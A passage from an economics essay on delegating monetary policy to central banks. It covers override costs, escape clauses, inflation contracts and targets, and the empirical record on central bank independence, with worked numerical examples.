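The principal never uses the override because the delegate can calculate exactly how far to go without triggering it. Geraats (2007), in *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique*, notes that overrides could happen if the delegate were unsure of the government's preferences. They could also happen if the delegate were unsure of the override cost, c. Governments do dismiss central bankers, and in this model a dismissal can only result from a miscalculation.

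A long record without overrides is therefore hard to interpret, because it could belong to a bank that the government cannot override or to one that always gives way in time to avoid an override. To tell them apart, one would have to look at how the bank behaves in large shocks, when the government cares most about policy. The model predicts that a bank that can be overridden will then move its policy towards the government's wishes.

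The principal also needs to know enough to judge whether an override is worthwhile. In Geraats's version of the model, the government sees how fast the central bank lets the money supply grow but does not fully see the shocks to which the bank is responding. When money growth is low, the government can't be sure whether the bank is being severe or offsetting a change in how quickly people spend their money, so intervening might be a mistake. This gives the bank some room to act even when c = 0, so secrecy can substitute for an override cost. Geraats suggests that the "monetary veil" Paul Volcker introduced as chairman of the Federal Reserve in October 1979 helped to deter Congress from interfering with his painful campaign against inflation.

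Secrecy is a poor substitute in one respect, because it protects a mistaken delegate as well as one who is only cautious. Geraats also finds that uncertainty about the central bank's goals, as opposed to uncertainty about the shocks, reduces the bank's freedom.

### Where the cost comes from

The 1992 model simply assumes that the principal faces an override cost. But a legislature that creates a central bank by passing a law can pass another law to abolish it, so something must make the second law costly. Lohmann took up this question in her 2003 essay, placing herself between Rogoff and Adam Posen. Rogoff's model in effect makes the cost infinite. Posen thought that independence in itself does not cause low inflation, a view that she says amounts to a cost of zero.

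Sometimes the obstacle is physical. A general who burns the bridge behind his army cannot easily retreat, and a country whose people do business in US dollars cannot surprise them with inflation, because introducing a new currency would take too long to go unnoticed. But most institutions rely on an audience cost, which is the override cost that observers impose when they punish the principal for breaking a commitment. Voters can remove the government, wage setters can demand larger rises, investors can move their money abroad and other governments can stop cooperating.

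Setting up the institution shows people what to watch for. Lohmann contrasts a man asking a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him with a couple exchanging vows in church before their relatives. The two may later disagree about whether the dinner conversation included a promise, but not about whether the wedding did. Similarly, a minister can claim that reporters misquoted a promise about inflation, but nobody can explain away the sacking of a central banker.

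Lohmann distinguishes two kinds of audience. A mass audience, such as the electorate, can punish a government severely, but it can follow only simple events and rarely listens to excuses. When France tied the franc to the German mark, French voters could easily see a devaluation. After German unification in 1990, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, set interest rates that suited Germany but not France. France might have had a good reason to abandon the tie, but few voters would have followed the explanation, and the government feared their reaction.

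An expert audience of bankers, trade unions, employers and academic economists can follow such explanations. From 1973 the Bundesbank announced a money supply target every year and regularly missed it. Each time it explained why to this audience, and by Lohmann's account its reputation did not suffer. But experts are few, and their disapproval may not make a government lose an election.

With an expert audience, c is no longer the same for every shock. The audience lowers it when circumstances justify a departure and keeps it high otherwise. An audience that could perfectly tell a response to a shock from a response to the temptation k would punish only responses to k. It could hold a like-minded policymaker to the ideal promise, and the principal would not need a conservative delegate. No such audience exists, so Lohmann recommends a mixture of imperfect ones.

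Her example is again the Bundesbank. Voters would punish a federal government that let inflation get out of control. Voters paid no attention to the bank's legal structure, but the governments of the German states did, because they appointed most of the bank's council and their house of parliament had to agree to any change in the law. Experts watched the money target. Each group guarded only the part it cared about, which left the bank some room to adapt.

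Lohmann also wants institutions to break without doing much damage when they no longer work. She borrows the German engineering term *Sollbruchstelle*, a part of a machine designed to break under stress so that the rest survives. The gold standard, under which countries fixed the value of their money in gold, had no such part, and countries suffered badly when they left it. The German federal government changed the structure of the central bank in 1957 and again in 1992, both times after long fights with the states. These changes hurt politicians politically without harming the economy.

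Lohmann's theory may explain too much. She offers two explanations of why countries that borrow from the International Monetary Fund so often break their loan conditions. The breaches may be excused departures, a sign of healthy flexibility, or they may show that no audience cares enough to punish them. Both explanations fit, and she gives no way to measure audience costs in advance to determine which is right. Her cases illustrate how an override cost could arise, but they do not test whether one did.

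### Rules with an escape clause

Instead of appointing a conservative delegate, a principal could adopt a simple rule and allow departures from it at a penalty. Flood and Isard (1988) proposed this in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, before Lohmann's article. The central bank follows the rule in normal times and uses its discretion only when a shock is large enough to justify the penalty. Like Rogoff, Flood and Isard doubt that anybody could write a more detailed rule in advance.

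For example, let χ = k = 1 in their formulas, and let the shock be equally likely to take any value between −2 and 2. Always setting inflation at zero gives an expected loss of 2.33, and full discretion gives 2.67. The best mixture of the two keeps inflation at zero for shocks smaller than 1.24 in either direction, which is 62% of the time, and gives 2.06. If shocks ranged only from −1 to 1, or less, always setting inflation at zero would be best.

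Flood and Isard want a central banker whose preferences resemble society's. In their scheme, the rule restrains the banker in ordinary times, so the banker's own preferences matter only in emergencies, when society wants a response that reflects its own preferences. Lohmann instead puts a conservative banker in charge in ordinary times and lets the principal's preferences exert pressure in emergencies.

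Both models assume the arrangement is settled at the start. In *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, Haubrich and Ritter (1995) let the government wait. In their example, it sees each year's shock and then decides whether to bind itself permanently to zero inflation. If it had to choose permanently between the rule and discretion, it would choose the rule whatever the shock. But because it can always commit later, it puts off committing in the 30% of years when shocks are large. They find that the same logic makes governments slow to abandon a commitment that they can reverse only at a cost.

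A more serious problem for escape clauses is that people may expect the government to use them too often. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studies a government that fixes its exchange rate but may devalue, at a political cost, when employment falls. If workers come to expect frequent devaluations, they demand higher wages to protect themselves, which reduces employment at the existing exchange rate. The government then finds devaluation worth the political cost after smaller shocks, so devaluations become as frequent as workers expected.

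In one of Obstfeld's examples, the government would offset three quarters of a shock if left to itself. He measures the harm of each arrangement by how much larger shocks would have to be to do equal damage under the ideal promise. A permanently fixed exchange rate does as much harm as shocks 100% larger. With the right political cost of devaluing, the figure falls to 87%, and the government devalues in about 13% of periods. But the same political cost is consistent with two other sets of expectations, which give 240% and 329%. In the worse of these, the government devalues almost every time, and the result is barely better than no commitment. When the temptation is half as large and the government would offset only half of a shock, there is a single outcome and the escape clause works. Obstfeld concludes that a country at serious risk of the bad outcomes might do better with a rate it cannot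 change.

Lohmann's delegate avoids this trap, at least in the one-period model. Under an escape clause, inflation jumps from zero to the discretionary rate when the government invokes the clause. A small rise in expected inflation can push many shocks past the threshold at once, and average inflation may then rise by more than expected inflation did. Lohmann's delegate gives way by degrees, so inflation does not jump. If πᵉ rises by 0.1 and χ = 1, the delegate's inflation rate rises by at most 0.05, whatever the shock. Since actual inflation always rises by less than expected inflation, only one value of πᵉ can turn out to be right. This protection lasts only while the delegate judges the principal's tolerance correctly. If it holds out too long and the principal overrides it, inflation jumps to the principal's preferred rate, and wage setters must then guess how often that will happen.

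## The case for a like-minded delegate with a different target or contract

Rogoff's conservative delegate and Lohmann's override both do worse for the principal than the ideal promise. In the worked example, with χ, k and σ² all equal to 1, they reduce the loss to about 1.73 and 1.72 respectively, compared with 1.50 under the promise. Part of the gap arises because conservatism distorts the response to shocks. In the 1990s several economists worked out how to remove the inflation bias without changing the delegate's priorities.

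### A charge for each unit of inflation

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, treated the central banker as an employee whose rewards depend on inflation. Suppose the principal appoints somebody with its own weight χ and charges them 2k for each unit of inflation. The delegate now minimises

χπ² + (y − k)² + 2kπ,

and, taking πᵉ and u as given, sets

π = (πᵉ − u)/(1 + χ).

Because the temptation k has dropped out, wage setters expect πᵉ = πᵉ/(1 + χ). This holds only if πᵉ = 0, so the delegate sets π = −u/(1 + χ). This is the ideal promise, and its loss in the worked example is 1.50.

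The charge has to be 2k per unit of inflation because, when employment is at its normal level, a little surprise inflation reduces the loss (y − k)² at the rate 2k. The delegate counts this gain but takes expectations as given, so it ignores the harm from raising them. The charge corrects for this, much as a tax on pollution does. Since the charge per unit is the same at every rate of inflation, it shifts the delegate's choice by the same amount whatever the shock.

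After a shock of −1, the charged delegate sets inflation at 0.5 and lets employment fall by 0.5, which leaves the principal with a loss of 2.50. Rogoff's delegate lets employment fall further, and the loss is 3.41. After a shock of +1, Rogoff's delegate does better, with a loss of 0.06 against 0.50, because it lets employment rise further towards the principal's goal. Averaged over the two shocks, the principal's loss is 1.50 with the charged delegate and 1.73 with Rogoff's.

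The principal also needs to know less to set the charge than to choose Rogoff's weight. The best weight depends on the variance of the shocks, whereas the right charge in the worked example is 2 whatever the variance. Walsh found that the result holds even when the central bank has private information, since the principal only has to observe inflation, not its cause. The charge also costs the delegate nothing on average, because the delegate pays when prices rise and collects when they fall.

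### A lower target

Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 1997, reached the same outcome without any payment. The principal gives a like-minded delegate an inflation target of −k/χ, and the delegate minimises

χ(π + k/χ)² + (y − k)².

Multiplying out the first term gives χπ² + 2kπ + k²/χ. The first two parts match Walsh's contract and the last is a constant, which cannot affect any decision. So the delegate behaves exactly as it would under the charge, and the loss is again 1.50.

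Svensson called Rogoff's delegate weight-conservative and his own target-conservative. A lower target does not change the response to shocks, so the target-conservative bank is always better in this model.

The delegate regularly overshoots its target. In the worked example, the target is −1 and inflation averages 0. If society's best rate were 2% and the inflation bias one point, the principal would set a target of 1% and get 2%. Svensson accepted that inflation might exceed such targets on average and that the public might not fully believe them, but he thought they were much easier to implement than contracts. A principal who adopts this scheme has to keep defending a target that everyone, including the delegate, expects inflation to exceed.

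The charge and the target stop being equivalent when nobody is sure of the delegate's preferences. *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty* finds that the charge then does better, because uncertainty about preferences makes inflation vary more under a target. For example, suppose the delegate's weight on inflation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, and wage setters cannot tell which. Under the charge, both kinds of delegate average zero inflation, and the principal's loss is 1.54. Under a target of −1, the delegate with the lower weight averages 0.43 and the other −0.14, and the loss is 1.72, only slightly lower than with Rogoff's delegate. The charge's advantage depends on which preference is uncertain. If the public were unsure how much the delegate minded missing the employment goal, a charge of 2k would be right for only one kind of delegate.

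### What the contract writer has to know

The charge works only on a delegate with roughly the right priorities. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, stressed that a contract based on inflation alone fails if the central bank does not share society's view of the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. If the principal imposed the charge on Rogoff's delegate, whose weight is 3.24, average inflation would be zero, but the delegate would still respond too little to shocks and the loss would be 1.64. A delegate who cared only about inflation and minimised π² + 2kπ would always hold inflation at −1. The loss would be 3.00, higher than with a like-minded delegate and no contract.

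So the principal must adjust the two remedies if it combines them, and it cannot leave the details to the delegate. Walsh points out that Rogoff's argument applies to the conservative banker too. A banker with a weight of 3.24 would gain by handing policy to somebody with a weight of about 7.9, who would gain by appointing somebody stricter still. Walsh finds that a central banker free to choose her own measure of performance ends up putting no weight on unemployment, however much society cares about it.

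*Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited* (Persson and Tabellini, 2024) restates the contract theory that its authors and Walsh developed in the 1990s and asks how much of it a principal could put into practice. Few central bankers pay fines for inflation. Persson and Tabellini interpret the charge more broadly, as a lower chance of reappointment or damage to a banker's reputation when outside reviewers criticise the banker's decisions. Sweden's parliament has commissioned four such reviews of its central bank, and in Norway independent economists publish one every year. Persson and Tabellini suspect that experts care much more about reputation than money. That makes the size of the charge hard to control, because a parliament cannot set the reputational harm from its criticism at exactly 2k.

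The right charge also depends on how tempted the central bank is to inflate, which varies in Persson and Tabellini's model. The natural level of output moves up and down, and households and firms see it before they form their expectations. When it is low, the central bank has further to go to reach its output goal and is more tempted to inflate, so the charge should be higher. A contract can adjust the charge in this way only if someone can prove what the natural level is, but economists estimate it from models that disagree. Persson and Tabellini conclude that a contract probably cannot depend on it.

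The best remaining contract combines a fixed charge with a penalty that grows with the square of inflation's distance from a target. The penalty should be heavier when the natural level varies more, and lighter when there are more of the shocks that the bank ought to cushion. This is close to inflation targeting as central banks practise it, but it no longer achieves the ideal rule. The squared penalty amounts to extra weight on inflation, so the contract reintroduces Rogoff's conservatism.

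### When wage setters learn part of the shock early

Herrendorf and Lockwood (1997) defend Rogoff directly in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*. In their model, wage setters learn something about the shock before signing contracts, so the inflation bias changes with the news. They find that a weight-conservative banker is worth having even if the government can also use an inflation contract, an inflation target, an employment target or any combination of these, provided the government cannot adjust the banker's instructions to every piece of news.

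To see why, split the shock u into a part a, which wage setters know when they sign, and a part b, which arrives later. Let a have variance α² and b have variance σ_b². If the delegate has weight w and pays the charge of 2k, inflation and employment are

π = −a/w − b/(1 + w) and y = a + wb/(1 + w).

When everyone knows a slump is coming, the delegate wants to inflate, wage setters allow for it, and inflation rises without saving any jobs. A fixed charge cannot prevent this, because the charge needed, 2(k − a), changes with the news. But a larger w helps, because it shrinks a/w.

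The principal's loss has the same form as in Rogoff's model, except that α² has replaced k² in the cost of the bias. The best extra weight is

ε = χ(α²/σ_b²)((1 + w)/w)³.

Because the charge already deals with the constant part of the temptation, conservatism only has to deal with the part that varies. If wage setters learn nothing early, α² is zero and the principal should choose a like-minded delegate. Any early news makes some conservatism worthwhile.

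In the table, χ = k = 1 and the total shock variance is 1, as before, but wage setters learn in advance the part of the shock that accounts for half of that variance.

| Arrangement | Weight w | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded delegate, no charge | 1 | 3.25 |
| Like-minded delegate, charge of 2k | 1 | 2.25 |
| Best conservative, no charge | 5.83 | 1.92 |
| Best conservative, charge of 2k | 3.24 | 1.87 |
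| Ideal binding rule | – | 1.75 |

In this example, a conservative delegate without a charge does better than a like-minded delegate with one, and adding the charge to a conservative delegate brings only a small further gain. The ranking of the first two reverses if wage setters learn less than about a fifth of the variance in advance. How much real wage setters learn is an empirical question, but I doubt that the share is close to zero, because wage contracts often last a year or more and news of a recession usually gets around.

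### Unemployment that lasts

Svensson found a related limit to his own proposal. Workers who lose their jobs one year may still be out of work the next, so part of each year's employment gap is already known when that year's contracts are signed. Suppose employment was 1 below normal last year and half of that gap carries over. Then a is −0.5, and considering this year alone, the right charge rises from 2 to 3 and the right target falls from −1 to −1.5. A constant charge and a constant target are still equivalent, but each removes only the average bias.

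Lasting unemployment also distorts how a like-minded bank responds to new shocks. A bank that lets employment fall today will be more tempted to inflate next year, and everybody will expect it to do so. It therefore inflates too readily now to avoid this. Svensson finds that under a constant target, inflation varies too much and output too little compared with the ideal rule.

Letting the target move with unemployment removes the bias, but inflation still varies too much. The target is lowest in a slump, so the bank misses it by the most then, which gives the bank a reason of its own to prevent slumps. A charge that moves with unemployment avoids this problem because both inflation and the expected payment average zero. If the principal can set only targets, it needs both of Svensson's kinds of conservatism. He shows that a weight-conservative bank with a target that moves with unemployment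 achieves the ideal rule.

Conservatism can be useful even when inflation is too low. *Conservatism and Liquidity Traps* considers a central bank that sometimes cannot cut interest rates because they are already at zero. Because people expect such episodes to recur, inflation stays below target even in normal times, as the bank trades inflation off against output. A banker who puts more weight on inflation brings it closer to the target and makes society better off, both in normal times and when rates are at zero.

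### Harm that nobody can measure

Every version of the contract or the target relies on an inflation figure that the principal can check. Setting this up takes work, as it did in New Zealand. The Reserve Bank Act of 1989 made the bank's governor personally responsible for price stability, which an agreement with the finance minister defined as consumer price inflation of 0–2%. The agreement listed acceptable reasons for missing this range, such as a change in indirect taxes, a natural disaster or a disease that killed much of the country's livestock. A governor who failed could lose the job. Walsh (1995), in *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?*, concludes that the Act is essentially a dismissal rule of the right kind, with a threshold that allows for supply shocks and errors in the price index. But because the government and the governor can renegotiate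 the target, the government has a reason to set the threshold too high, whether or not it would enforce the rule.

Inflation is about as measurable as a policy outcome can be, but it is still hard to judge a central bank by it. Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, notes that interest rates affect inflation with a lag of one and a half to two years. Other disturbances also affect inflation in the meantime, and a bank that misses its target can blame those. Svensson proposes judging the bank by its own published forecast, which works only where people understand the process well enough to forecast its outcome.

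Financial crises are harder to address with an inflation target. Persson and Tabellini consider a central bank that buys large quantities of assets to support the economy. These purchases may raise the risk of a crisis years later. If the bank takes account of only part of that risk, a constant inflation target makes the problem worse, because buying assets helps the bank hit the target. They suggest adding financial stability to the bank's mandate, but concede that it would be difficult to hold a bank accountable for it.

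Suppose the harm is so rare that it will probably not happen during any delegate's term, and that nobody can measure how close it came. A charge collected only after a disaster would have to be enormous. If a decision raises the yearly chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.2% and is worth a year's salary to the delegate, the charge must exceed a thousand years' salary to deter it. Nobody could pay that, and a disaster might leave nobody to collect it. A numerical target doesn't help either, since the measured harm would be zero under both careful and reckless delegates. Choosing a delegate by their priorities may then be the only option left, because a delegate who minds the harm more than the principal does will act on that concern without any measurement. This conclusion is an inference from the models, none of which includes a harm of this kind.

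Work on a different problem gives some support for appointing a more cautious delegate. In *Institutions for Monetary Stability*, Romer and Romer (1997) were concerned that policymakers might misunderstand the economy as well as give in to temptation. They proposed that elected leaders appoint trustees, who would choose the policymakers and leave them free to set both the goals and the policy. This also relies on choosing people instead of fixing a target, but they wanted independent specialists and did not argue for people more cautious than society.

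The principal could instead restrict what the delegate may do. Walsh cites work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom which implies that when a job has several objectives, the employer should use weak incentives and limit the employee's freedom to act. But such limits are crude rules and do badly when surprises are large.

Choosing a delegate by priorities is also harder when the harm is rare. Rogoff's reply to Canzoneri relied on a candidate's record. A banker who has only pretended to be tough on inflation will produce inflation within a few years, and it will show up in that record, but someone who has only pretended to worry about a rare disaster may never leave any evidence of the pretense.

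## The objection that whoever appoints can also dismiss, and the record of central banks

Every arrangement so far works only if the principal mostly leaves its delegate alone. Rogoff assumed that it would. In Lohmann's model, the principal can interfere but incurs a loss, whose size it chooses when it appoints the delegate. If in practice the principal cannot make that loss much larger than zero, a conservative banker, an inflation contract and a low inflation target are all of little use.

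### Moving the problem instead of solving it

Bennett McCallum made this objection in 1995, in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*. A government that wants surprise inflation once wage setters have signed their contracts will also want to dismiss a banker who refuses to supply it. Wage setters can foresee the dismissal as easily as the inflation. On this view, appointing the banker only moves the commitment problem from interest rates to the appointment. McCallum argued in *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence* that contracts penalizing the governor for inflation do no better, because the problem belongs to the government and the central bank together. A finance minister who would welcome more inflation has no reason to enforce the penalty.

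This leaves supporters of delegation with a dilemma. If the government can bind itself to leave a banker alone, it could have bound itself to low inflation without the banker. If it cannot bind itself, the banker makes no difference. A partial answer is that some promises are easier to keep than others. The ideal promise about inflation has to cover every possible shock, whereas a promise not to dismiss somebody takes one sentence, and anyone can see whether the government has kept it. But there still has to be a penalty for breaking it.

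Henrik Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, made the size of that penalty the centre of the analysis. The government in his model can change the delegation after the public has formed its expectations, but only at a cost, and how much delegation helps depends on that cost. The one-period model shows why. Let χ = k = 1, leave out shocks, and suppose that the delegate's instructions would produce inflation of x, which wage setters expect. By tearing up the instructions and setting inflation itself, the principal would reduce its loss by (1 − x)²/2. Wage setters will believe in x only if this gain is no larger than the override cost c. The lowest inflation rate that the principal can credibly instruct is therefore

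1 − √(2c).

When the cost c is zero, the rate is 1, which is the full inflation bias, and McCallum is right. A cost of only 0.02 lowers the rate to 0.8, a cost of 0.125 halves it, and a cost of 0.5 removes the bias.

The principal's temptation to interfere also depends on the kind of delegate. Under Walsh's charge, the principal would always like inflation to be 0.5 higher than the delegate makes it, and would gain exactly 0.5 by cancelling the charge, whatever the shock. With Rogoff's delegate (w = 3.24), the principal would gain only 0.24 by interfering in a year without a shock, but 0.74 after a shock of −1 and 1.53 after a shock of −2. So if c were 0.6, the principal would never cancel Walsh's charge, but would threaten Rogoff's delegate after any shock worse than about −0.8.

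Adam Posen's *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (1993) argued that independence lasts only where a politically influential group, usually the financial sector, dislikes inflation enough to defend the bank. Posen scored countries on features that he expected to make the sector more hostile to inflation or more influential, such as a federal constitution. The score predicted low inflation, and legal independence added nothing to the prediction. In Jensen's terms, Posen held that the cost c depends on who would make trouble for the government after a dismissal, so a country that copied the Bundesbank's statute without Germany's savers and banks would gain little from it.

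### Why replacing the delegate may not pay

Defenders of delegation reply that changing the law or replacing the delegate takes time and happens in public. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, answer McCallum by describing how political institutions can slow a change in the delegation, reduce what the government gains from it or prevent it. They give the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation. Its statute is part of a treaty that the member states can amend only unanimously.

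Delay helps because people use the time to protect themselves. Take the example without shocks again, with a delegate who holds inflation at zero and a principal whose loss is 1. The government announces that somebody who shares its own aims will take over. Before the newcomer starts, a share s of workers signs new contracts that allow for the inflation to come. Inflation then turns out to be 1/(2 − s), and the government's loss is

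2/(2 − s)².

If nobody has signed a new contract, the loss falls to 0.5. If half the workers have, it falls only to 0.89, and if more than about 59% have, the government is worse off than if it had kept the old delegate. Once everybody has signed, the loss is 2, and it stays there until the government can restore the old arrangement. So a government facing annual wage contracts and a removal process that takes a year gains nothing by starting the process, even if doing so does it no political harm.

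This protection is weaker when the government wants to reduce its debt. Someone who holds a thirty-year fixed-rate bond can sell it on hearing the news, but the government still owes the buyer the same sum, in money that will be worth less.

A government can also undermine a central bank without dismissing anyone. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, Debelle and Fischer (1994) set out a model in which the government chooses taxes and spending, the bank chooses inflation, and the money the bank creates helps pay for the spending. If the government sets its spending first and the bank responds, inflation is higher than if both decide at once, provided the government cares less about inflation than the bank does. If the government can fix both taxes and spending, the bank must print the difference, whatever the banker prefers. In this model, a bank can also be too independent. If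 it creates no money, the government must raise more from taxes that discourage production, so output is lower even though inflation is zero.

### Pressure that stops short of dismissal

Most political pressure on central banks takes the form of telephone calls, speeches and hints about reappointment. The economist Carola Binder found that about 10% of central banks face such pressure on average, and that it is associated with higher and more persistent inflation. Starting from this finding, Halac and Yared (2020), in *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure*, study how well a central bank can do if nobody can force it to keep a promise.

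In each period of the model, the bank faces some pressure to stimulate the economy, and only the bank knows how much. Before the pressure arrives, the bank wants low inflation just as society does, and it knows it will want low inflation again in later periods. Only the effect of today's choice on what people will expect tomorrow can restrain it.

The best arrangement has two regimes. In the hawkish one, the bank has an inflation cap. Under light pressure, it may set inflation below the cap. Under heavier pressure, it wants to exceed the cap but stays at it, because breaking it would raise everyone's inflation expectations. Under extreme pressure, it breaks the cap and sets the inflation rate it wants. The economy then enters a dovish regime with an inflation floor, and the bank has to produce enough inflation to satisfy the floor before people will believe in the cap again. This high inflation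 serves as a punishment that the bank will carry out, since a bank under pressure wants to inflate anyway.

The punishment is necessary because only the bank knows how much pressure it was under. If everyone could see the pressure, people could excuse just the extra inflation it made unavoidable, and prices would be back under control in the next period. Because people cannot see it, a bank could always claim to have been under great pressure. The effects of a few weeks of extreme pressure can therefore outlast the pressure.

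The best cap depends on how often extreme pressure occurs. If such pressure is fairly likely, the cap should be loose enough that the bank never breaks it. If it is rare, a tight cap that the bank occasionally breaks is better, because inflation is lower in all the other periods. So a central bank that misses its target once in a generation may be working under the best available arrangement. In Lohmann's model, by contrast, the principal never has to use its override.

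Halac and Yared do not include a conservative banker, but their model can accommodate one. Suppose the banker minds inflation twice as much and faces the same pressure. The banker would then want half as much inflation under any given pressure. The punishment would also matter half as much to the banker, because inflation during it would be half as high. The harm depends on the square of inflation, so it would be a quarter as large before the banker's doubled dislike of inflation is counted. Every inflation rate in the model halves, including the cap, so inflation is lower in good times and bad, but the banker breaks the cap exactly as often as before.

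### What the cross-country evidence measures

The best-known evidence for independent central banks is in Alesina and Summers (1993). *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* compared 16 developed countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Inflation also varied less where banks were more independent. Independence had no clear relation to the rate of economic growth or its variability. Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini, who had found much the same in 1991, called independence a free lunch.

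In Rogoff's model, a conservative delegate makes employment less stable. The finding that output does not suffer supports central bank independence, but it fits poorly with Rogoff's explanation of why independence works.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers scored laws rather than measuring conservatism. They looked at, for instance, who appoints the governor, how long the term is and whether the government can overrule a decision. These provisions are closer to the override cost c than to the weight w. Debelle and Fischer distinguish goal independence, the freedom to choose what monetary policy should achieve, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to achieve it. New Zealand's 1989 Act gave its central bank only instrument independence. Some indices also gave points to banks whose statutes put price stability first, which makes a link between high scores and low inflation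 less surprising.

Outside rich countries, the law is a poor guide to what happens. When Alex Cukierman added developing countries to the sample, the link between legal independence and low inflation disappeared. He and his colleagues then counted how often each country changed its central bank governor between 1950 and 1989. Iceland did so about once in 33 years and Argentina almost every year. Countries that changed governors more often had higher inflation and, later work found, slower growth. This measure is closer to McCallum's worry, since it reflects whether governments leave the central bank alone. But high turnover may be a result of inflation as well as a cause, because a government may sack a governor for letting inflation get out of control. A long term doesn't always mean independence either, since a governor who does as the minister asks may keep the job for decades.

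A dislike of inflation among the public could also explain both the laws and the low inflation. Let one country have χ = 1 and another χ = 2, with k = σ² = 1 in both. If both appoint like-minded delegates, inflation averages 1 in the first country and 0.5 in the second. If each instead appoints the best conservative delegate, the second picks the stricter one, with a weight of 5.35 against 3.24, and has inflation of 0.19 against 0.31. Anybody comparing the two would see a tougher central bank and lower inflation in the second, and could easily credit the bank with a difference that would exist without it. Debelle and Fischer reach the same conclusion from their own model, though they note that each country still does better with a suitably conservative bank than without one.

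Later studies have weakened the correlation further. In *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), Campillo and Miron found that openness to trade and other economic conditions explained inflation better than the central bank's legal status. In *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Revisited* (2010), Klomp and de Haan used data on more than 100 countries from 1980 to 2005, let the effect of independence differ between them, and found a significant effect in only a minority.

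*When Does Policy Reform Work?* by Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) is the most useful of these studies here. It compares the effects of making central banks more independent in countries whose constitutions and courts constrained politicians to different degrees. Reforms lowered inflation most where the constraints were moderate. Where constraints were weak, politicians could ignore the new law, and where they were strong, there was little bad policy left to correct. This is roughly what Jensen's model predicts if c depends on the whole political system and a central bank law can only add to it. The finding also gives McCallum and Posen a good deal of support in countries where nobody can hold the government to its laws.

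### The predicted loss of stabilisation

Rogoff's prediction is easier to check by comparing two countries whose central banks plainly differed. Between 1960 and 1992, according to Debelle and Fischer, prices rose by an average of 0.84% a quarter in Germany and 1.19% in the United States, while both economies grew by 0.73% a quarter. The variance of inflation was 0.43 in Germany and 0.69 in the United States, and the variance of growth was 1.42 in Germany and 0.88 in the United States. Germany's lower, steadier inflation and less steady output are what Rogoff predicts a conservative delegate will produce, although two countries are a small sample.

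Across all the industrial countries in their sample, the pattern reverses, and countries with more variable inflation also had more variable growth. This result is statistically significant only if Greece is included, but even without Greece there is no sign of the trade-off that Rogoff's model implies. The model can produce such a pattern if countries face shocks of different sizes. For example, a country with σ² = 1 and the best conservative delegate has variances of 0.06 for inflation and 0.58 for employment, while a country with σ² = 4 and a like-minded delegate has a variance of 1 for both. Debelle and Fischer think that this is part of the explanation, since countries with independent central banks probably have more disciplined governments, which cause fewer shocks. They also suspect that such banks have abler staff. If countries do face shocks of different sizes, comparisons between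 them that ignore this will hide any loss of stabilisation.

Another test measures the economic cost of bringing inflation down. The table gives Debelle and Fischer's estimates for periods in which inflation fell.

| Country | Period | Output lost (% of GDP) | Fall in inflation (points) | Output lost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1969–71 | 6.29 | 2.14 | 2.94 |
| United States | 1974–76 | 9.56 | 4.00 | 2.39 |
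| United States | 1980–84 | 16.20 | 8.83 | 1.83 |
| United States | 1989–93 | 6.05 | 2.03 | 2.98 |
| Germany | 1965–67 | 6.22 | 2.43 | 2.56 |
| Germany | 1973–77 | 11.20 | 4.23 | 2.64 |
| Germany | 1981–86 | 21.20 | 5.95 | 3.56 |

Reducing inflation usually caused larger output losses in Germany than in the United States. The theory predicts the opposite, because the Bundesbank's reputation should have led workers and firms to believe its announcements. Most of the difference between the two countries comes from the 1980s, when inflation started at 12.1% in the United States and 5.9% in Germany, and there is evidence that inflation responds more readily to a slump when it starts high. But Debelle and Fischer compared recessions since 1962 across the industrial countries and found that output losses were larger where the central bank was more independent, even after they allowed for the starting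 rate of inflation and differences in labour markets.

These losses support only part of Rogoff's argument. A conservative delegate should accept a deeper recession to keep inflation down, so a larger total loss fits. The loss per point of inflation does not fit, because in the model it is the same for every delegate, and a trusted delegate should need no recession to lower expected inflation. Debelle and Fischer conclude that independent banks get no credit for their reputation in the labour market and have to prove their toughness there each time. That undermines the central mechanism of Rogoff's model, in which wage setters ask for smaller rises because they know the delegate is conservative. It fits the version in which people doubt the delegate's preferences, so that even a true conservative has to go through a period of low employment.

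### Recognising a conservative in advance

Rogoff's reply to Canzoneri assumed that the public can judge candidates by their backgrounds. Two bodies of work suggest that they can. In *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2021) studied members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, from 1951 onwards. For each member, they calculated the inflation a person would expect based only on the inflation of their own lifetime, with recent years counting for more. Members with higher figures were more likely to vote for tighter policy, gave tougher speeches and forecast higher inflation. Interest rates were also higher when the committee's average was higher, even after accounting for the state of the economy. The clearest case is Henry Wallich, who lived through the German hyperinflation of the early 1920s as a child and dissented 27 times as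 a Federal Reserve governor.

An appointing body can easily look up a candidate's age and country of birth, but these facts may not identify the right sort of conservative. The calculation concerns what members expect inflation to be, and a person who expects more inflation is a pessimist in the sense of the first section, not necessarily a conservative in Rogoff's. Such a person's caution should fade after enough years of stable prices. A government also cannot find many candidates who remember high inflation if there has been none for thirty years.

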